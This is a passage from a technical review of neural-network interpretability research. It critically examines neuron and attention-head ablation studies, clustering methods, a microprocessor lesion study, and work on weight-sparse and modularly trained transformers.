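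| 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 | 2.6 | 26.4 |

The drop within the domain keeps growing as the set of removed neurons grows, while the ratio steadily falls. If each domain had a compact module, the drop should level off once the set included the whole module. This looks more like a gradual series, in which the most specific neurons come first and increasingly general ones follow. The neurons may specialise by domain without dividing into modules with clear boundaries.

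Han and colleagues illustrate the separation between language and physical reasoning with Qwen2.5-32B's answers to a question about two rubber bands, one of which had spent several days in a hot car. The answer was physically correct but ungrammatical after they zeroed language neurons, and grammatical but physically wrong after they zeroed physical-reasoning neurons. This double dissociation is striking, but it comes from a single question, and they zeroed the top 5% of neurons to make the errors visible. Ablating that many neurons is much less specific than ablating fewer, at least when the ablation uses patching.

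### A modest effect on social reasoning

Social reasoning has the weakest result of the four domains. Removing its neurons lowered accuracy by 7.9 points on other social tasks and by 2.0 points on the remaining tasks. The first drop is about four times the second, which is almost the same ratio as for physical reasoning, but both drops are about half as large.

To test whether the gap could be due to chance, Han and colleagues randomly reassigned the domain labels to tasks 10,000 times. About 7% of the reassignments gave a gap at least as large. For the reverse comparison, between the 7.9-point drop and the 3.7-point drop on social tasks when other domains' neurons were removed, the figure was about 15%. Both figures are above the usual 5% threshold, so the average over six models leaves real doubt about whether the social neurons are specific to social tasks.

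The results from Qwen2.5-32B alone are somewhat stronger. Patching lowered accuracy by 5.6 points on other social tasks and by 1.5 points on tasks in other domains. The drops were 1.9 and 0.6 points with mean ablation, and 1.5 and 0.6 points with zero ablation. For each method, randomly reassigning the labels produced a gap this large at most about one time in a thousand. The drops are small, but they are hard to explain as general damage, which would have harmed the other domains just as much.

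The drop may be modest because the social tasks have less in common than the tasks in other domains. One task is to judge whether Ali believes that a candle is in the bakery after seeing it there, and another is to judge whether it is immoral to let a colleague take the blame for a shared mistake. The sets of neurons for the social tasks overlapped by 8.6%, the lowest of the four domains. If each task has its own small unit, ablating one task's neurons would have little effect on the others. Alternatively, each task may use far more than 0.1% of the neurons, in which case ablating any set of that size would have little effect on any task.

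The comparison that Han and colleagues left out as trivial would help decide between these explanations. If ablating the neurons for the pride-and-shame task lowered accuracy on that task by 40 points, that would favor the first explanation, while a drop of only 8 points would favor the second.

### What selection by task leaves open

Tasks in the same domain share vocabulary and format as well as the kind of reasoning they require. To check the role of vocabulary, Han and colleagues also grouped the tasks by how similar their prompts were. They scored how well each grouping matched the four domains, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for chance. Grouping by shared neurons scored 0.78, while the best of four measures of word and sentence similarity scored 0.39.

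Han and colleagues also repeated the analysis with GPT-2 Small, which can do most of the language tasks but not the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from reasoning but didn't clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning. They take this as evidence that the separation depends on the model being able to do the tasks. This control is weaker than it seems because GPT-2 mostly gave the same answer to both versions of a reasoning problem. Attribution patching is used to find neurons that change the answer between the two versions, so there was almost nothing to find in GPT-2.

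Format is harder to rule out because seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two worked examples before the question, and three of the social tasks use a similar one. The scores also come from the last token before the answer, so they may favour neurons that help output the answer over neurons that help compute it. Most arithmetic tasks have numbers as answers, so the same number-outputting neurons could matter for all of them. Researchers could test this by asking some arithmetic questions as multiple-choice questions with letter answers. If the selected neurons are involved in the arithmetic itself, ablating them should still lower accuracy.

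Even a perfect result would not show whether the neurons in a set work together. Attribution patching scores each neuron separately, so 2,000 neurons that each contribute a little independently would produce the same ranking as 2,000 that depend on one another. The method also can't find a function that nobody has turned into a task.

### Groups found by clustering neurons

*NEAT* zeroes a cluster of neurons associated with a concept such as hate speech. To find the cluster, it averages the last-layer vectors from 2,000 hateful sentences into one concept vector and feeds this vector to GPT-2 Large as if it were a token. It then uses the k-means algorithm to group the neurons by their activations and ranks the groups by their average effect on a list of hateful words.

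The groups are less meaningful than the word "cluster" suggests. The algorithm receives only one number for each neuron, so it can only divide a line into intervals. Two neurons with activations of 5.0 and 4.9 will usually end up in the same group even if one promotes hateful words and the other promotes place names. The procedure doesn't check whether neurons are active on the same texts or affect the same predictions.

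The ranking has problems too. It adds up the absolute changes in the log-probabilities of the chosen words, so a neuron that suppresses hateful words can score as highly as one that promotes them. It also passes each layer's output directly to the final prediction step, skipping the layers in between, so it estimates a neuron's direct effect and leaves out any self-repair in later layers.

Comparing a cluster with individually chosen neurons is fair only if both groups are the same size. GPT-2 Large has 36 × 5,120 = 184,320 MLP neurons, so dividing them into 100 clusters gives an average of about 1,843 neurons per cluster. Zeroing a cluster of that size could easily do more damage than zeroing the ten highest-ranked neurons, the number *NEAT* removes in its main test on hate speech, so the extra damage would not be evidence that the cluster is a unit.

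A better-known example is Monitor, a tool Transluce released in 2024 that uses neuron descriptions to help people investigate a model's mistakes. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct sometimes answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.8, and Monitor linked the error to neurons with descriptions about Bible verses. This makes some sense, because verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. Removing these neurons raised the model's accuracy at comparing numbers by 21 points.

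This is evidence that the neurons interfere with comparing numbers, but not that they form a unit for Bible verses, because the experiment measured arithmetic. The label would be supported if ablating the neurons made the model worse at tasks about the Bible, and if ablating equally active neurons with other labels didn't improve its arithmetic as much.

### Testing groups of attention heads

Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, tested more directly whether removing a group of parts that are active together harms the model more than removing other parts. The parts were attention heads, but the same question applies to neurons.

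Xu ran each model on 2,000 texts and recorded how strongly each head focused on any single token. Xu counted a head as "on" for the half of the texts where its focus was strongest, then used the Ising model from physics to estimate how well each head's state predicts another's, given the states of all the others. A clustering algorithm used these estimates to divide the heads into communities.

Xu then zeroed a whole community and compared the damage with that from five random sets of the same number of heads. The score is

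z = (change from the community − average change from the controls) / standard deviation of the controls

Xu calls this a closure test. A community passes if ablating it raises the loss and lowers both accuracy and the correct token's logit, with clearly larger effects than ablating the controls. Four tests used dense models, and the fifth used OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. The synthetic texts contained repeated patterns for the model to continue.

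| Model and text | Heads removed | Change in loss | Average change for controls | Loss score | Target-logit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, synthetic | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 | +1.83 | −2.68 |
| Pythia 1B, synthetic | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 | +2.05 | −2.06 |
| OLMo 1B, natural | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 | +36.4 | −50.9 |
| Pythia 1B, natural | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 | +1.95 | −52.5 |
| OLMoE, natural | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 | −5.64 | −2.97 |

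Xu counts the first four as passes, though the second is a weak one. The clearest pass is OLMo on natural text. Removing ten heads there reduced the share of correct predictions from 27.8% to 10.4%, while removing random heads slightly lowered the loss.

The two scores for Pythia on natural text, +1.95 and −52.5, seem to contradict each other. Xu's explanation is that the community is important but later parts of the model make up for much of its loss. A simpler explanation follows from the definition of loss:

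loss = log(sum of e^logit over all tokens) − logit of the right token

On average, the right token's logit fell by 3.00 and the loss rose by 0.05. The first term of the loss must therefore have fallen by 2.95, so the logits of the right token's main competitors fell almost as much as its own. Subtracting 3 from every logit would leave the model's predictions unchanged but give a huge target-logit score. Most of the 3.00 drop is therefore weak evidence of damage. The ablation did some harm, since accuracy fell from 27.9% to 21.1%, but much less than the score of −52.5 implies.

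Xu recommends the target logit as the main measure, but this example is a good reason not to use it alone. The logit difference between the correct token and its competitors avoids the problem, because a change that shifts all logits by the same amount cancels out.

### A real pattern that failed the test

The OLMoE result is the most useful of the five because the statistics looked good before the ablation. When Xu clustered the heads using all the natural texts, the communities had no relation to the heads' known roles, such as attending to the previous token. Xu then divided the texts into four groups by which experts the model used and clustered the heads separately for each group. In one group of 637 texts, the communities' agreement with the known roles was 0.191. Ten random divisions of the same texts gave best scores that averaged 0.085 and never reached 0.191, so the pattern was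 probably real.

Removing the most isolated community from that group nevertheless lowered the loss from 4.20 to 3.55. On the other texts, where the community should have mattered less, the loss fell even more, from 7.65 to 6.40. Random controls also lowered the loss, but by much less. Heads can therefore have related activity without together helping the model predict text.

The right token's logit fell by 1.52 on the 637 texts. Xu describes this as the wrong direction too, although under the paper's own criteria a falling logit counts as damage. But the loss also fell, by 0.65, so the first term in the equation for loss must have fallen by 2.17, which means the right token gained relative to its competitors. The ablation improved those predictions on average, so the community fails the test.

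However, the link between the statistical pattern and the community that failed the test is weak. The agreement of 0.191 described all the communities in that group of texts, while only 2 of the 22 heads in the tested community had a known role. A different community might have passed. OLMoE is also only one mixture-of-experts model, so this result can't establish that such models in general lack groups of this kind.

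The passing results also have limits. With only five controls, the smallest p-value from the formula given earlier is (0 + 1) / (5 + 1) = 0.17, however large the damage. A standard deviation estimated from five values is also unreliable. If the controls follow a bell curve, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, so a score of 1.95 could be anywhere from 0.7 to 3.3. Xu drew the controls for the two synthetic tests from the same layers as the community, but the general procedure draws them from anywhere in the model. If the natural-text tests followed the general procedure, their controls were poorly matched, because those communities lie entirely in the first few layers.

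The search also depended partly on known functions. Xu did not use the heads' known roles to form the communities, but did use them to choose how many communities to make and which one to test. OLMo could barely do the synthetic task, getting 20 of 2,000 answers right (1.0%) before ablation and 5 (0.25%) afterwards. With so few correct answers, it is hard to say what the five removed heads were for.

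Xu also looked at heads during training and found that a recognisable attention pattern doesn't guarantee an effect. At one early checkpoint of Pythia, some heads already attended strongly to the previous token, but removing them improved the loss. At an early checkpoint of OLMo, heads that would later attend to the first token hardly attended to it yet, but removing them clearly reduced accuracy. In both cases, describing the heads by what they attend to would have been misleading.

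### Large effects without a clear function

Relying on ablation alone can lead to the opposite mistake of assuming that a group with a large effect must have an understandable job. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues gave an early warning about this in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (2018). They deleted units from image classifiers one at a time and compared the damage with how selectively each unit responded to a single class of image. The selective units, which are the easiest to describe, were no more important to the network than units with no obvious preference.

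Sawmya, Kong and colleagues reported a similar mismatch in language models in *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity* (2025). They call a neuron entangled if it gives very different outputs for similar inputs. A few neurons in each layer are highly entangled, and their outputs follow a distribution far from the usual bell curve. The researchers named them Wasserstein neurons, after the distance they used to measure this difference. These neurons have an unusually large effect on the model's accuracy.

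Entanglement differs from polysemanticity, because a neuron that distinguishes "can" from "can't" should also respond very differently to similar inputs. But entanglement makes a neuron hard to describe from a few examples, since small changes in the text can completely alter its activation. A researcher who keeps only the clusters with the largest ablation effects may therefore end up with some of the neurons hardest to interpret. If such a cluster contained Wasserstein neurons, comparing it with matched controls of ordinary neurons would make it look even more unusual, and only testing its label on new text could show whether the researcher understood what it did.

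## Evidence from networks with known or imposed structure

When ablating a group of neurons in a language model has little effect, researchers have no known structure against which to check whether the group is a real unit. They do know the structure of systems that people designed, and they can know part of a network's structure if they train it in a way that forces that structure to be simple. Researchers can use these systems to test whether a real unit can have a weak effect and whether a group that isn't a unit can have a strong one. For example, in the hand-built matching network described earlier, zeroing a pair of neurons that wasn't a unit had a strong effect.

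### Removing transistors from a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested neuroscientists' methods on the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and game consoles. Engineers understand it at every level, from single transistors to whole programs. Jonas and Kording simulated the chip, removed each of its 3,510 transistors one at a time, and checked whether three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, still started.

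| Effect of removing the transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games fail | 1,560 |
| One or two games fail | 385 |
| No game fails | 1,565 |

Some of the 385 transistors each stopped only one game when removed, but no transistor in this chip has the function of running a particular game. They carry out simple functions, such as adding binary digits. A transistor whose removal stops only Donkey Kong might, for example, handle a kind of addition that only that game happens to need while it starts. A researcher might call it a "Donkey Kong transistor" because it looks perfectly specific when the other two games still run without it.

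This illustrates the earlier point that specificity depends on which jobs researchers compare. A game is a complicated job, and a detail of its code can determine whether it needs a particular transistor. Physical reasoning may be just as complicated relative to a neuron. If ablating a set of neurons harms only the physical tasks that Han and colleagues used, those neurons might do something more basic, such as comparing two sizes, that the other tasks didn't happen to require.

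The chip also shows that removing a functional part can have no measurable effect. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors did not stop any of the three games from starting, although the designers presumably included most of those transistors for a reason. The only test was whether the games started, so many of the chip's functions may never have affected the result.

Better tests would have shown that the label "Donkey Kong" was wrong. Jonas and Kording expect that the pattern wouldn't generalise to other games, so trying a fourth game would probably have been enough. They also think they would have learned more from the experiment if the processor had repeated a single arithmetic operation at every step. Removing a whole adder instead of one transistor should harm every program that adds. But rejecting a wrong label doesn't supply the right one. Someone still has to think of addition, and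 testing more games would not suggest it.

Jonas and Kording checked other methods against the known design too. The activity of five transistors closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel drawn, though none of them directly helped set it. Most pairs of transistors had almost uncorrelated activity, yet groups of 64 were far from independent. A search based on pairs would therefore miss much of the structure, as in the four-neuron network. An algorithm that grouped transistors by their connections did better, separating those that store information between clock cycles from those that reverse a signal. Jonas and Kording say that even this falls far short of explaining how the chip works.

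Jonas and Kording note that brains are far more redundant and robust than chips, and self-repair suggests that language models are too. So experiments on a processor can't show how often redundancy hides real units in language models.

### Circuits planted in a transformer

A closer comparison is a transformer with an algorithm deliberately built into it. Programmers can write a short program and compile it into a transformer's weights with a tool such as Tracr, so they know which parts do what. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues included two circuits built this way in the tests described earlier, and both passed, unlike the four circuits from trained models. A true circuit can therefore pass, which makes it harder to blame the other four failures on impossibly strict tests.

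Two successes are too few to estimate how often the tests reject a true circuit. The researchers knew where the planted circuits were, so the result doesn't show that a search would have found them. The circuits also weren't clusters of neurons.

By planting clusters of neurons in a network, researchers could replace the invented numbers in the earlier calculation with measured ones. They could plant 20 clusters, some with backups, ablate each cluster and 100 random groups of the same size, and count how often each kind had a weak effect. The rates might differ in an ordinary model, where training determines how much the clusters overlap.

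### Transformers with very few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code instead of planting an algorithm. They limited each neuron to a few connections by setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A neuron that can write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream can't easily spread a concept over many of them.

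To find the circuit for a task, they gave every node an on/off switch. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a block reads or writes one coordinate of the residual stream. Switching a node off fixes it at its average value (mean ablation). An optimiser adjusted the switches to reach a target loss with as few nodes as possible. The usual target was 0.15, the loss of a model that always gives the right token a probability of 86%.

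Gao and colleagues did this for 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right closing bracket. At any given loss, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted Python code equally well. The circuits could still do the tasks when every other node was mean-ablated, and ablating only the circuits severely harmed performance. The second result is better evidence than the first because the optimiser had selected the circuits to work on their own.

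One circuit decides whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. It uses two neurons in the first MLP layer, with roughly these activations (the numbers are invented):

| | Opening double quote | Opening single quote | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quote detector | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Quote-type neuron | 1 | −1 | 0 |

An attention head in a later layer uses the detector to select which earlier token to read, then copies the quote-type value from that token to the current one. A positive value makes a closing double quote more likely, and a negative value a closing single quote. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

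The two neurons are an example of a functional unit. The head needs the detector to find the opening quote and the quote-type neuron to determine its type. Ablating either neuron should therefore hurt performance on the task, but that wouldn't show that the neurons do different things. Gao and colleagues could identify the different roles by tracing the connections, which is practical because the two neurons and the attention channels they feed have only 41 connections to the rest of the network.

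Their explanation of another circuit passed a harder test by predicting mistakes that the full model makes. This circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model predicts two brackets when the average is above 0.15. A list with two open brackets in 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model correctly predicts two. In 40 tokens, the same two brackets average only 0.05, so the model should wrongly predict one. Gao and colleagues found that the full model does make this mistake on long lists. They could also make it predict two brackets for a simple list by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment beforehand. Few explanations of clusters in ordinary models have predicted such surprising mistakes.

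The bracket circuit also shows that ablation can mislead even in a very sparse network. Two successive attention layers write the nesting depth to the same coordinate. Zeroing the later layer's output there raised the loss on general Python code by 0.004, but replacing that output with a rescaled copy of the earlier layer's signal raised the loss by only 0.0007. The later layer mostly amplifies the earlier layer's signal, so zeroing its output raised the loss mainly by weakening that signal, not by removing information.

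Another problem is that activation patching can miss part of a circuit. In one task, the model has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a piece of text. Each pair of prompts uses the same variable name, so patching between them leaves the name unchanged and misses the part of the circuit that copies it. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found that it was easier to get good scores with patching than with mean ablation, but the resulting circuits were less satisfying as explanations. This supports the earlier concern about Han and colleagues' patching results, that a neuron could matter for a task without differing between the two prompts.

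These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and at a given size, sparser weights make a model's predictions worse. Wider models have a better trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Even in the models they studied, the circuits for more complex tasks spread some concepts over several nodes that also did other jobs. The researchers suggest that a little superposition may be useful to the model, or that a much wider model wouldn't need it. If superposition is useful even in models trained to have so few nonzero weights, neat clusters are unlikely to be common in dense models.

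### Modules that a sparsity penalty produces

A milder approach penalises large weights during training without fixing how many may remain. In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) applied this penalty to a network with three hidden layers of 300 neurons. The network had to calculate a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) at once from two binary numbers, a and b. The design did not assign any part of the network to a particular calculation.

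To find a module for each calculation, they set each weight to zero, one at a time, and measured how much the answer changed. In each layer, they selected the quarter of weights with the largest effects, leaving out any with almost no effect. The modules are therefore sets of weights rather than neurons, chosen by their effect on a particular task. They then kept only a module's weights and set the rest to zero.

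Without a penalty, each module had nearly a quarter of all the weights and did its calculation incompletely. With a fairly strong penalty, the modules were much smaller and performed almost as well as the full network. The penalty also made the weights more specialised. In the last hidden layer, a measure of how concentrated each weight's importance was on a single calculation rose from 0.28 to 0.88. Specialisation changed much less in the first layer, where weights continued to serve several calculations. A penalty that shrinks weights without pushing them to exactly zero gave larger and less specialised modules.

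The modules were still not very selective. Shi, Ouyang and Qian divided a module's accuracy by the full network's accuracy on the same calculation. In versions trained with extra emphasis on ab or a(a + b), this ratio was only about 0.16 to 0.19 higher for a module's own calculation than for the others. The gap can't be much more than 0.5, because accuracy is the share of binary digits that are correct, and guessing gets about half of them right. Even so, a gap of 0.16 to 0.19 means a module could also do a good part of the other calculations.

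Keeping one module and silencing the rest tests whether that module can do a calculation on its own, but not whether the full network needs it, since another module might be able to do the same calculation.

In another experiment, Shi, Ouyang and Qian joined modules together to calculate a(a + b). The addition module found a + b, and the multiplication module multiplied the result by a. If a is 3 and b is 2, the modules should give 5 and then 15. The researchers also calculated a² and ab separately and added them, which should give 9 + 6 = 15. With strong penalties, both methods were at least as accurate as the full network. This is good evidence that the modules add and multiply, because each had to work on inputs from another module, although the researchers helped by rounding the intermediate answers to zeros and ones. Joining modules also worked without any penalty, though it took many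 more weights, so the penalty made the modules compact but wasn't needed to make them reusable.

### Training neurons to form separate clusters

Other researchers have trained networks so that their neurons form clusters, with few connections between one cluster and another. Filan and colleagues did this in small networks with little loss of accuracy. In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) gave each neuron a position in space and penalised long connections, so that neurons that worked together would end up close together.

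Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, rewarded the separation directly. They measured it as

C = sum of squared weights within clusters / sum of all squared weights

If a neuron has a weight of 3 to its own cluster and a weight of 1 to another, C is 9/10. Training minimised the usual loss minus λ × C, where λ sets how strongly a high C is rewarded. The neurons were divided into equal clusters by position before training, so the clusters had no function to begin with. The experiment can therefore show whether separate connections lead to separate functions.

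An early version of the paper reported that the clusters specialised. In an image classifier with four clusters, one could recognise deer on its own, and the network failed on deer without it. A later version compared the clusters with arbitrary groups of neurons in ordinary networks and found no clear advantage in specialisation. A Gemma language model trained this way on chemistry questions performed worse, and its clusters didn't specialise in particular topics. The later version concludes that the clusters don't bring the expected benefits for interpretability.

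In GPT-2 Small, three or four of the four groups in the ordinary model could often predict the right token on their own. In the modular model, no group could do so in 80% of cases, and when any could, it was usually only one or two. This could mean that the modules have different functions, but it could also mean only that they are weak on their own. If each group were right about 5% of the time, independently of the others, at least one would be right in about 20% of cases, and in nearly all of those only one or two would be.

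Circuits for recognising each class of image did become smaller, with those in the ordinary network having 61% more parameters on average. The connections between clusters made up less than 0.4% of the parameters, so removing them can't explain the difference, and the training must have changed the rest of the network too. But a smaller circuit doesn't have to lie within one cluster. These results show that a network's connections can form clearly separate clusters without each cluster having a separate job, so finding such clusters in an ordinary model would not show that they are functional units.

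### Whether ordinary models have the same structure

Finding modules in a network trained to be modular doesn't show that ordinary language models contain similar ones, because the training may have created them. Direct comparisons point to a difference between weight-sparse and dense models. Gao and colleagues found much larger circuits in dense models than in sparse ones, and *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models had individually understandable roles, which wasn't true of dense models, including Pythia-70M.

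Sparse and dense models behave alike in some ways. Gao and colleagues found that tokens that are hard for one to predict are usually hard for the other, about as consistently as for two dense models trained from different starting points. Long lists also caused dense models of similar ability to predict the wrong bracket. The dense models may therefore average over the text too, but models can make the same mistake for different reasons. Even the same algorithm could involve very different groups of neurons.

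Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with linear maps that translated between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's quote-type signal from double to single and used the maps to apply that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce a single quote. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. The dense model therefore seems to represent the type of quote in a way that matches the sparse model's signal. However, the map can turn one coordinate of the sparse model into a direction across all the coordinates of the dense model's residual stream, so the dense model could carry the same information without a small cluster of neurons dedicated to it.
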